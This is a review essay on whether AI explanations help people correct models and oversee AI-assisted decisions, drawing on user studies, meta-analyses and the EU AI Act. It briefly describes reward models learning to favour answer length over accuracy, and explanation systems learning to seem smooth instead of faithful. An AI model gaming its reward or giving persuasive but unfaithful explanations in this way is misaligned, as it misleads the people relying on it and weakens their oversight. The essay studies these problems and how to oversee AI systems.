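In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had a model advise 12 people with dermatological expertise as they diagnosed skin conditions and 104 others as they played blackjack. The participants came to agree with the model more often but did not become significantly more accurate. Of the 52 blackjack players who could edit the model's concepts, only 23 did, and about two-thirds of their edits looked more like experiments than corrections. Editing often increased their trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

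Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise that study for its small groups and for using sliders to adjust yes-or-no concepts. In their own two experiments, 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person saw ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. About a third of the 173 people who could edit concepts never did.

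In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They identified the bird correctly in 88% of the cases where they made an edit and in 79% of the cases where they didn't. Overall, people who could edit were right 83% of the time, against 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants who never edited were excluded, accuracy in the editing group rose to 86% and the difference became statistically significant. This may be because the remaining participants were keener, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email task.

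Editing did not improve accuracy on emails, which was 82% with edits and 83% without. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helps only when people find the task hard and can easily check the concepts. People can see a striped chest, but they may disagree about whether an email creates "time pressure". A loan concept such as "irregular income" is probably harder to check than a striped chest but easier than "time pressure".

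### Correcting a system without explanations

Ordinary active learning relies on people throughout training but gives them no explanations. The 37 labellers in Kulesza and colleagues' study had even less help because they also had to choose the messages themselves, yet they produced the highest-scoring classifiers.

Developers of chatbots use human judgement in a similarly opaque way. In preference training, people compare two answers and pick the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number r that predicts people's choices. A common version is

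P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The people who make the comparisons shape its behaviour considerably, and they don't need to know anything about how it works.

Both methods show that people can guide a learning system that isn't explainable. But a label or a choice records only what someone wanted, not why. Suppose people prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers are usually longer. The reward model may learn to favour length, because the comparisons are consistent with a preference for either accuracy or length. The coloured images had the same ambiguity. A person who saw an explanation of the reward model's scores could object to the use of length directly. Without that explanation, an engineer has to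 suspect the problem and collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

Without explanations, people also have less information for judging how far to trust a model they have taught. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to active learning helped crowd workers calibrate their trust in the model and let them give richer feedback.

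Preference training can also shape the explanations themselves. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) describes systems that learn from users' comparisons of the reasons given for a recommendation. Users would then influence how the system explains its recommendations, but they may well prefer smooth explanations to faithful ones, in which case the system would learn to produce smooth ones.

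### How corrections go wrong

#### Unfaithful explanations

People can correct only the reasons they are shown. Ross and colleagues built a dataset that mixed measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, and their network came to depend on the flowers. LIME flagged only one important input, a tumour measurement, so someone who relied on it would have left the dependence on flowers uncorrected. Teso and Kersting found that LIME can explain the same prediction differently on different runs, so they ran it ten times and kept the inputs that came up most often.

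The penalty method has its own fidelity problem because it relies on gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes in the input. If a score drops sharply at one postcode boundary and is flat on either side, the measured sensitivity and the penalty are zero for almost every applicant, yet the boundary still determines who gets a loan. *Right for Better Reasons* objects more generally that gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary, and proposes constraining influence functions instead, which estimate how the training data affect the model.

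Even faithful explanations can give a false overall impression if the program chooses which cases to explain. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this "narrative bias". If the bank's program asks only about applicants near the borderline, the clerk may never see a group that the model confidently and wrongly refuses. They suggest that the program should instead give a global explanation and let the person pick the cases. Their evidence comes from an early prototype.

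#### Wrong corrections

Most of the successful experiments assume the person is right. A clerk might mark "time in current job" as irrelevant because he knows several reliable customers who change jobs often, even though job changes predict missed payments in the bank's records. The penalty would then suppress useful information.

The bank could not detect this from accuracy alone. A good correction lowered the beet network's accuracy on the original images by four percentage points, and a bad one might cause the same drop. The two can be told apart only on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works, such as the images with the agar replaced. For the same reason, Ross and colleagues advise against choosing the strength of the penalty by accuracy on data that contain the same misleading clues. They suggest raising the strength until the penalty and the prediction error are about the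 same size.

People cannot rely on their impression that a system is improving. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had participants review a system whose accuracy stayed at 80% whatever they did. In a face-detection task with 107 people, participants thought the system was getting worse, and those who redrew the boxes around faces judged the change more harshly than those who only marked answers right or wrong. In two text tasks with 144 and 94 people, participants thought the system was getting better, whether or not they had given feedback. According to the abstract, correcting objective errors lowered trust, but the face-detection experiment showed no significant effect on trust.

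#### People's time

Marking reasons takes longer than giving labels, and nobody knows in general how many corrections a model needs. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, changing the rule a network used took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some annotated images, 50 were enough. Schramowski and colleagues avoided most of the work because one judgement covered all their images. A bank could likewise tell a model to ignore postcode for every applicant. But if the rule were "ignore debts the applicant has already paid off", someone would have to check each file for those debts.

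## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

Most people who work with AI only decide whether to follow a model's advice, as the loan clerk does, and never correct the model itself. The research agendas assume that explanations help people make this decision well. If the clerk can see why the model gave an applicant 52 points, he should be able to tell good advice from bad, and he and the model together should decide better than either would alone. In the hundreds of experiments that bear on this hypothesis, AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but explaining the advice has often added little.

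### What a joint gain requires

Suppose the bank tests the clerk on 100 old loans by asking him which customers repaid. For each loan he sees the model's yes-or-no answer, which is right in 80 cases. If he accepts 90% of the 80 right answers, he gets 72 cases right. If he also rejects 40% of the 20 wrong answers, he gets another 8 right, because the only other answer is the correct one. His total is 80, so the bank would have done just as well with the model alone.

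More generally, let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right advice that the person accepts, and r the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Their joint accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)r

and it exceeds the AI's own accuracy, p, only if

r / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the rate at which the person rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject correct advice. When the AI is correct 80% of the time, the right side is 4, so the clerk gains only if he is more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. With rejection rates of 40% for wrong advice and 10% for correct advice, he is exactly four times as likely, so he gains nothing.

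| How the clerk treats the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of it | 100% | 0% | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| As in the example | 90% | 40% | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Half as likely to reject any advice | 95% | 20% | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| More suspicious of all advice | 85% | 60% | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 95% | 60% | 76 + 12 = 88 |

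An explanation that only makes the model more convincing could move the clerk from the second row to the third. He would reject four fewer good answers but accept four more bad ones. Researchers call rejecting good answers underreliance and accepting bad ones overreliance. To reach the last row, he needs an explanation that affects him differently when the model is wrong than when it is right.

Improving on the person alone is much easier. If the clerk gets 70 cases right without the model, every row in the table is an improvement. Researchers call this human augmentation, and reserve "synergy" or "complementary performance" for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. An experiment can therefore show augmentation without showing synergy.

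Overreliance often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, gives a standard definition that includes errors of omission and commission. For example, a clerk makes an error of omission if he misses a forged payslip because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission if he refuses a reliable customer because the system recommended refusal. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay alert to this bias, as *Beyond Automation* notes.

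### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), the most cited summary of the evidence, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

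The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses this system to analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images, from an almost entirely new set of studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 74 papers, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
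| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over the person alone |

Both analyses show augmentation without synergy. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger of the two alone. This loss is less robust than the gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappears from the 2024 analysis when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. In the 2026 analysis, it shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 without the outliers, and the estimate rests on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

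The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing participants an explanation made no significant difference to either measure, and neither did showing them how confident the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give both topics less attention. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this result exploratory, since they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

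Even if the 2026 result holds, it doesn't show that explanations improve judgement. When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, even a meaningless explanation can raise their scores by making them accept more of its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link with explanations only for augmentation. To support the hypothesis behind the agendas, a study would also have to show that explanations bring people closer to synergy.

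The averages also hide large differences between comparisons. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 98% of the variation in synergy was not due to sampling error. An average near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that some help and others harm. Only experiments that vary the explanation and nothing else can distinguish these possibilities.

### When reasons persuade too well

In early experiments of this kind, people detected fake hotel reviews, predicted loan defaults and judged medical risks more accurately when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in nearly all of them, the AI was considerably more accurate than the participants and would have done better without them.

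One of their examples is a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked online workers to estimate house prices with the help of models that displayed the most important features of each house. In the comparison that Bansal and colleagues chose, the workers' estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without a model and $232,000 with one. The model alone was off by $200,000, so the workers would have done better still by copying its answers.

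Bansal and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with 1,626 participants, choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

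People and AI together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations did not increase this advantage. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, as in the third row of the clerk's table.

Part of the reason is that an explanation of this sort shows only the evidence for the AI's answer. A beer review might open with praise and end with a complaint. If the AI wrongly rates it as positive and highlights the praise, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint. In a pilot study with 150 people, highlighting the words for both verdicts reduced overreliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Showing both sides only when the AI was unsure also brought no significant gain.

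The clerk faces the same difficulty. "Her debts are high" is true of many customers who default and of many who repay, so it sounds just as sensible when the model is wrong, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model. The clerk may take a plausible reason as evidence that the prediction is correct. He often needs to know something the model left out, such as the customer's new job, and a list of the model's reasons will not contain it.

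### The cost of checking

People can sometimes detect a wrong answer but don't make the effort. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can accept advice, for example by making them wait. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that this reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice. That resembles the fourth row of the table, where the clerk becomes more suspicious of everything. Participants also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose software by asking clerks which version they preferred might choose badly.

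Vasconcelos and colleagues think that overreliance is often a strategic choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it, and chooses by weighing the effort of each option against the value of a correct answer. Many earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much work to check as the task itself. For example, in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the ingredients. Checking the total meant estimating the calories in each ingredient.

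They tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, which matches the earlier results. In hard mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation. Explanations that took less effort to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger payment for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

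These are the clearest experimental results in favour of explanations, and they also show that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it to see whether it runs into a wall. The clerk can confirm that the applicant has the debts the model counted, but he cannot check whether 12 points is the right penalty for them. Explanations for tasks like his may need to point to something a person can verify, since a clearer display of the same weights would still leave him unable to check them.

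A clerk with forty files a day and no reward for catching errors has good reason not to check the AI's output, whatever the screen shows him. In an experiment on shortlisting job applicants with AI, *Check the box!* found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the system's output.

### Who is better at the task

The 2024 analysis suggests that whether the person or the AI is better at the task matters more, on average, than explanations. When people were better, the human-AI combination did better than either alone (an effect size of +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

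Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so to beat it in either one, people had to be about 2.7 times as likely to reject its advice when it was wrong as when it was right. They managed this with birds but not with hotel reviews. The researchers' explanation is that people who know a subject are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. Someone who can judge a review only slightly better than chance will also struggle to tell whether the AI has misjudged it.

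The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a person to improve on its decisions. If the bank's model were right in 95 of 100 cases, the clerk would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice to improve on it. A clerk who rejected one right answer in ten would get at most 90.5 cases right, even if he caught every one of the model's errors. An explanation would have to prevent almost all rejections of correct advice as well as reveal the model's rare errors.

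In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) rightly object to firms that use the phrase "human in the loop" as proof of safety, but they also infer from these findings that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The 2024 analysis doesn't support that. When the AI was stronger than the person, people who used it outperformed people without it by 0.74, a larger gain than when the AI was weaker. A better model would probably improve the clerk's decisions. It would also increase what the bank gives up by letting him overrule the model, but that loss is measured against the model working alone.

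### Experiments with professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public. Trained professionals might use advice more critically, and in the best case they do. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals to look for a torn ligament in knee scans from 200 patients. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI advice and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI.

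The study's best-known figure is that 132 of the clinicians' 290 mistakes with AI (45.5%) were cases they had diagnosed correctly without it and got wrong after seeing wrong advice. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. But the 132 cases were less than 2% of the 8,000 readings, and in 833 others the AI's advice led a clinician to correct a mistake.

The published breakdown also lets us calculate a figure missing from the headline results: the AI alone was right in about 91% of the readings. Clinicians with AI advice were therefore more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. They reached the correct diagnosis in more than 99% of the cases where the advice was right and in two-thirds of those where it was wrong. Even the 15 clinicians who did not specialise in sports injuries, and who scored only 79% by themselves, reached 95.5% with the advice,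 so people and an AI can do better together even when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

The clinicians got no explanation of individual diagnoses, but they saw beside each one how often the AI had been right when it was equally confident in an earlier set of 2,273 scans. Before the test, the researchers had shown them examples of right and wrong diagnoses and warned them not to depend on the AI when its confidence was low. The clinicians could also read the patient's medical history, whereas the AI had learned from scans. The study shows that experts can catch many of an AI's errors without an explanation, but it can't show which of these things mattered or whether an explanation would have helped further.

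#### Explanations that did not protect clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations with more than 450 clinicians, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. The clinicians read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause (HealthDay, 2023). Jabbour notes in the MDedge article that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI.

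AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a standard model made clinicians more accurate. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers used a common type of explanation for images, so the result is weak evidence about better ones, but hospitals that rely on this type should not expect it to expose a biased model.

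Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. In an older study of mammograms, wrong AI predictions misled even highly experienced radiologists, although less than they misled novices, according to the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, quoted by TechTarget. In a more recent study led by Filippo Pesapane, six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations three times: unaided, with AI advice, and with advice plus heat maps of the areas that had influenced it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category so that the errors were plausible but not obvious. Radiologists again followed wrong advice. The study had only six readers, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

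#### Explanations that bankers saw and did not act on

The experiment closest to the loan clerk's position comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

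A third of the professionals decided alone, a third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The explanations, generated with LIME, appeared as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, so a man might have two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

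The professionals gave equal weight to advice from the fair and generic models. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The advice still had an effect even though the screen showed the discriminatory reason with a written warning.

The professionals rejected much of the AI's useful advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use machine advice, rather than automation bias. However, the professionals still adopted some of the AI's prejudice.

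Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanations changed. It does show that an accurate, clearly displayed explanation may not be enough, and the follow-up interviews suggest why. Participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. Someone who puts the company first can understand an explanation and still see no reason to act on it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends setting clear rules for overriding advice and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

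### How far the negative results reach

Many experiments recruit online workers, who have little training and little at stake, so defenders of explainability can fairly object to the choice of participants. The 2026 analysis found that these workers benefited less from AI than other people did. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), which describes two experiments on prostate cancer diagnosis with radiologists, says that studies with experts remain rare because they are hard to organise. However, explanations did not significantly help the clinicians in Jabbour's study either, which weakens the objection.

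The tasks are also artificial. Misjudging a beer review has no serious consequences, and a session usually ends before participants can learn how a system tends to fail. A clerk who used the same model for a year might learn to recognise the explanations that accompany its mistakes, but only if he found out which decisions were mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained about a lack of such feedback.

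Some of the explanations were poor, and an experiment with a poor explanation can't settle whether a good one would help. LIME, which the Joint Research Centre used, reproduced models much less accurately than SHAP in Selbæk and Hammer's test, and a heat map shows which parts of the input influenced a network but not how the network used them. Better writing may not solve the problem, however, because a skilled writer who has to justify a wrong answer will make a convincing case for it. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations written by human experts, and these raised acceptance of wrong answers too.

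Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure because it counts every error equally, whereas a hospital may accept several needless tests to avoid missing one cancer. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that including people who lower the average may make sense if they prevent rare and very costly errors, and that augmentation is the right standard where law or ethics rules out full automation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly treat taking over from a failing system and detecting its errors as less demanding goals than synergy, and say that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight. Explanations can also be useful for purposes other than making the immediate decision. The heat maps that exposed the sugar beet network's reliance on the gel helped its developers, whether or not they would have helped a farmer judge a leaf. The refused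 applicant may want reasons to challenge the decision, even if those reasons don't make the clerk more accurate.

These points limit what the experiments disprove, but they aren't evidence that explanations improve decisions. A bank can plant faults in its models to test whether explanations help it find them, but to support a claim that explanations help clerks decide better, it needs to show that the clerks' decisions improve. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, still describe the research on AI advice for clinicians as mixed, often for unclear reasons. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews generally recommended remedies for bias without pooling evidence on whether the remedies work.

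### When gains do appear

Joint gains are most likely when the person has knowledge that the AI lacks. The birdwatchers had their own skill, and the clinicians had the patient's history. Such knowledge gives people grounds to disagree with the AI that don't depend on its explanation. At the bank, this would mean giving the clerk information the model didn't have, such as documents or an interview.

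Dividing the work also seems to help. In most experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them different parts of the task in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. In the much larger 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. This result is exploratory, like the one on explanations, but more encouraging because it extends to synergy. The bank could, for example, have the model assess the repayment history and ask the clerk only whether the applicant's new employment contract is genuine.

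Another option is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues used their results to find the range of AI outputs in which advice on knee scans would do more harm than good. They estimated that hiding the advice in that range would have cut cases of automation bias by 41.7%, although they calculated this from the same readings rather than from a new trial. In another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding advice helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing all of it was better when the AI was more accurate.

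Explanations are most likely to help when they make an error easy to find and the person has a reason to look for one. A clerk can't check "Debt lowered this score by 12 points," but he can check "This score includes a car loan of 6,000 euros that was still open in March" against a particular document. If the applicant has a letter showing that she paid off the loan in April, he can reject the score for a good reason. If she doesn't, the check has taken him about a minute.

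## What does effective oversight require, and does EU law require explainability?

A bank clerk has a letter showing that an applicant has paid off her car loan and that her score is therefore wrong. The letter helps her only if the bank lets him change the score, he is alert enough to read the letter properly, and he cares more about getting the case right than about clearing his desk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to give a general account of when oversight works. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably.

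### Four conditions

A person can prevent a harm only if some action would prevent it, she knows which one, she is able to go through with it, and she wants to. Sterz and colleagues make each of these a condition for effective oversight.

| Condition | Definition | How the loan clerk could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world | His "override" button adds a note to the file, but the refusal goes out anyway |
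| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation in which she has to decide | He can't tell which applicants the model misjudges |
| Self-control | The person can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out | After 200 files he no longer takes in what he reads |
| Fitting intentions | The person's intentions suit her role | He earns a bonus for speed and approves whatever the screen shows |

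Under their definition, a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The first three together make her morally responsible for reducing the risk, so the researchers summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

How much of each condition a person needs depends on the system. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. An admissions officer using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to ignore a recommendation and report problems to the supplier.

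Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the words "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the definition suits many settings. But this means nobody can tell from the definition in advance what level is required. If the clerk misses half of the wrong scores, the bank can always conclude afterwards that he didn't know enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will succeed.

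### Where explainability fits

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that can help or hinder oversight, and match each to the conditions it affects. They group transparent models, explanation methods, what-if analyses and log files as "system understandability", which helps only with epistemic access, while training can help with all four conditions. Understandability is one of eleven factors that can improve epistemic access. Others include expertise in the subject, a well-designed job and the habit of forming an opinion before looking at the system's output. They matched factors to conditions by reasoning from earlier studies, and say some of the links still need empirical research.

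An explanation cannot make a fake override button work or a tired clerk alert, though it might indirectly affect the clerk's willingness to act. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they couldn't justify rejecting it. An explanation that showed an outdated debt could give the clerk the information he needs to justify an override, but he could get the same information from a log of the inputs.

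Several kinds of information can improve epistemic access, and most of them don't reveal how the model reasons.

| What someone overseeing the loan model may need to know | What could provide it |
|---|---|
| How often the model is wrong about self-employed applicants | Error rates for that group |
| Whether this score deserves a second look | An uncertainty estimate |
| Which debt figure and which version of the model produced the 52 | A log |
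| How the model treats people with two part-time jobs | Tests with invented applications |
| Why this applicant's debts cost her 12 points | An explanation |

Sterz and colleagues describe a use for the "conformity" methods also mentioned in the 2019 roadmap. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, rather than a margin around a number. If the set has one member, the system decides by itself, and if it has more, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people and systems together decided more accurately when the person could choose only from the proposed set. For loans, the possible answers would be "will repay" and "will default", and the clerk would see only the applicants for whom the model proposed both. The clerk would never see the cases in which the model was confident and wrong, so someone else would have to check a sample of the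 decisions the system made by itself.

The conditions can also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured what people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, if a bank removes the clerk's real choices, he may also pay less attention to the explanations it gives him.

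An overseer's self-control and intentions depend heavily on how the organisation designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy. Designers may not be able to stop somebody with bad intentions, but a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. Explanation software does not address this part of the problem.

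### Organising oversight across several people

The four conditions describe one person, whereas a hospital or bank usually divides oversight among several people. In the summer of 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out how such arrangements should look. In the resulting framework, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they succeed to the extent that they make harms less likely and less severe.

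This definition is based on the results of oversight, so it is easier to test than a list of conditions. If the clerk is well informed, alert and free to act, but applicants suffer as many wrongful refusals as before, his oversight is ineffective.

The framework separates the task layer, where people do the work with the AI system, from the oversight layer, where people watch over that work. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with software that looks for bleeding in head scans.

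| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find acute bleeding and give a diagnosis | Correct diagnostic errors and fix problems in the workflow |
| Technology | An AI tool that highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of bleeding | Software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes |
| People | Radiologists and emergency doctors who use the tool | A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, and safety officers who watch for changes in the tool's performance |
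| Organisation | Clinical protocols and IT systems | Time for reviews, and channels for reporting problems |

A radiologist can have a role in both layers, as the tool's user and as its overseer, like the loan clerk who both signs decisions and checks them.

Gaube and colleagues subdivide the oversight layer into at least three layers, similar to those Baum and Laux suggest. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist rewrites an AI-generated report about one patient. Systemic oversight changes the system or the way people use it. For example, a developer may notice that the tool has become less accurate over several months and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer reviews patient reports and orders the tool to be retrained.

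People in these layers depend on each other. If a new scanner causes false alarms, the radiologist can reject them one by one, but the alarms will continue until she tells somebody who can change the tool.

#### Three goals of increasing difficulty

Oversight can aim at handover, error detection or synergy, and the need for explanations differs between them. In a handover, the radiologist takes over when the tool fails or reaches the limits of its competence. She needs a clear warning and enough awareness of the patient's situation to continue safely. The tool may not have produced a result to explain.

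To detect errors, she has to notice when the tool has missed a bleed. An explanation might help, but she can also find the bleed by reading the scan herself. Synergy is harder because she must also avoid overruling the tool when it is right. In experiments, explanations have rarely helped people achieve synergy.

Gaube and colleagues say that transparency "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight. They use the term to cover explainability, measures of the risks that people are monitoring, and information about uncertainty. They also write that explainability has had limited effects and does not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. In their account of monitoring, explanations are one signal alongside logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts. Overseers must have the right signals, notice them and interpret them correctly, so even a faithful explanation doesn't help if nobody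 looks at it.

#### The template and the open questions

The researchers turned their framework into a template in which organisations record who does the task, how the AI system can fail, who monitors it, what authority these people have and how they should decide when to intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template can expose gaps in a plan. But the researchers tested their own template, and these exercises provide no evidence on whether it reduces harm.

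Gaube and colleagues leave open which monitoring and intervention tools people must have, when it is reasonable to make a person responsible for oversight, and how overseers can keep their skills when AI does most of the work that used to give them practice. They also leave open how to evaluate oversight and what should happen where meaningful oversight is impossible. A legal duty to oversee a system does not answer the last question, because it assumes that meaningful oversight is possible.

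### What the AI Act demands

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists credit scoring among the uses the Act classifies as high-risk, along with certain uses in education, hiring, public administration and medicine.

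Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to do five things. The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers the deployer's duties on staff, monitoring and records.

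Shortly before the Act became law, Sterz and colleagues compared Articles 14(4) and 26(2) with their four conditions. The wording of the five abilities has not changed since, so the comparison still applies. The table includes it and applies the same reasoning to the other provisions.

| Provision | What it demands | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Epistemic access |
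| 13(3) | Instructions on accuracy, risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, logs | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(a) | Ability to understand the system's capacities and limits, and to monitor it | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(b) | Ability to remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| 14(4)(c) | Ability to interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
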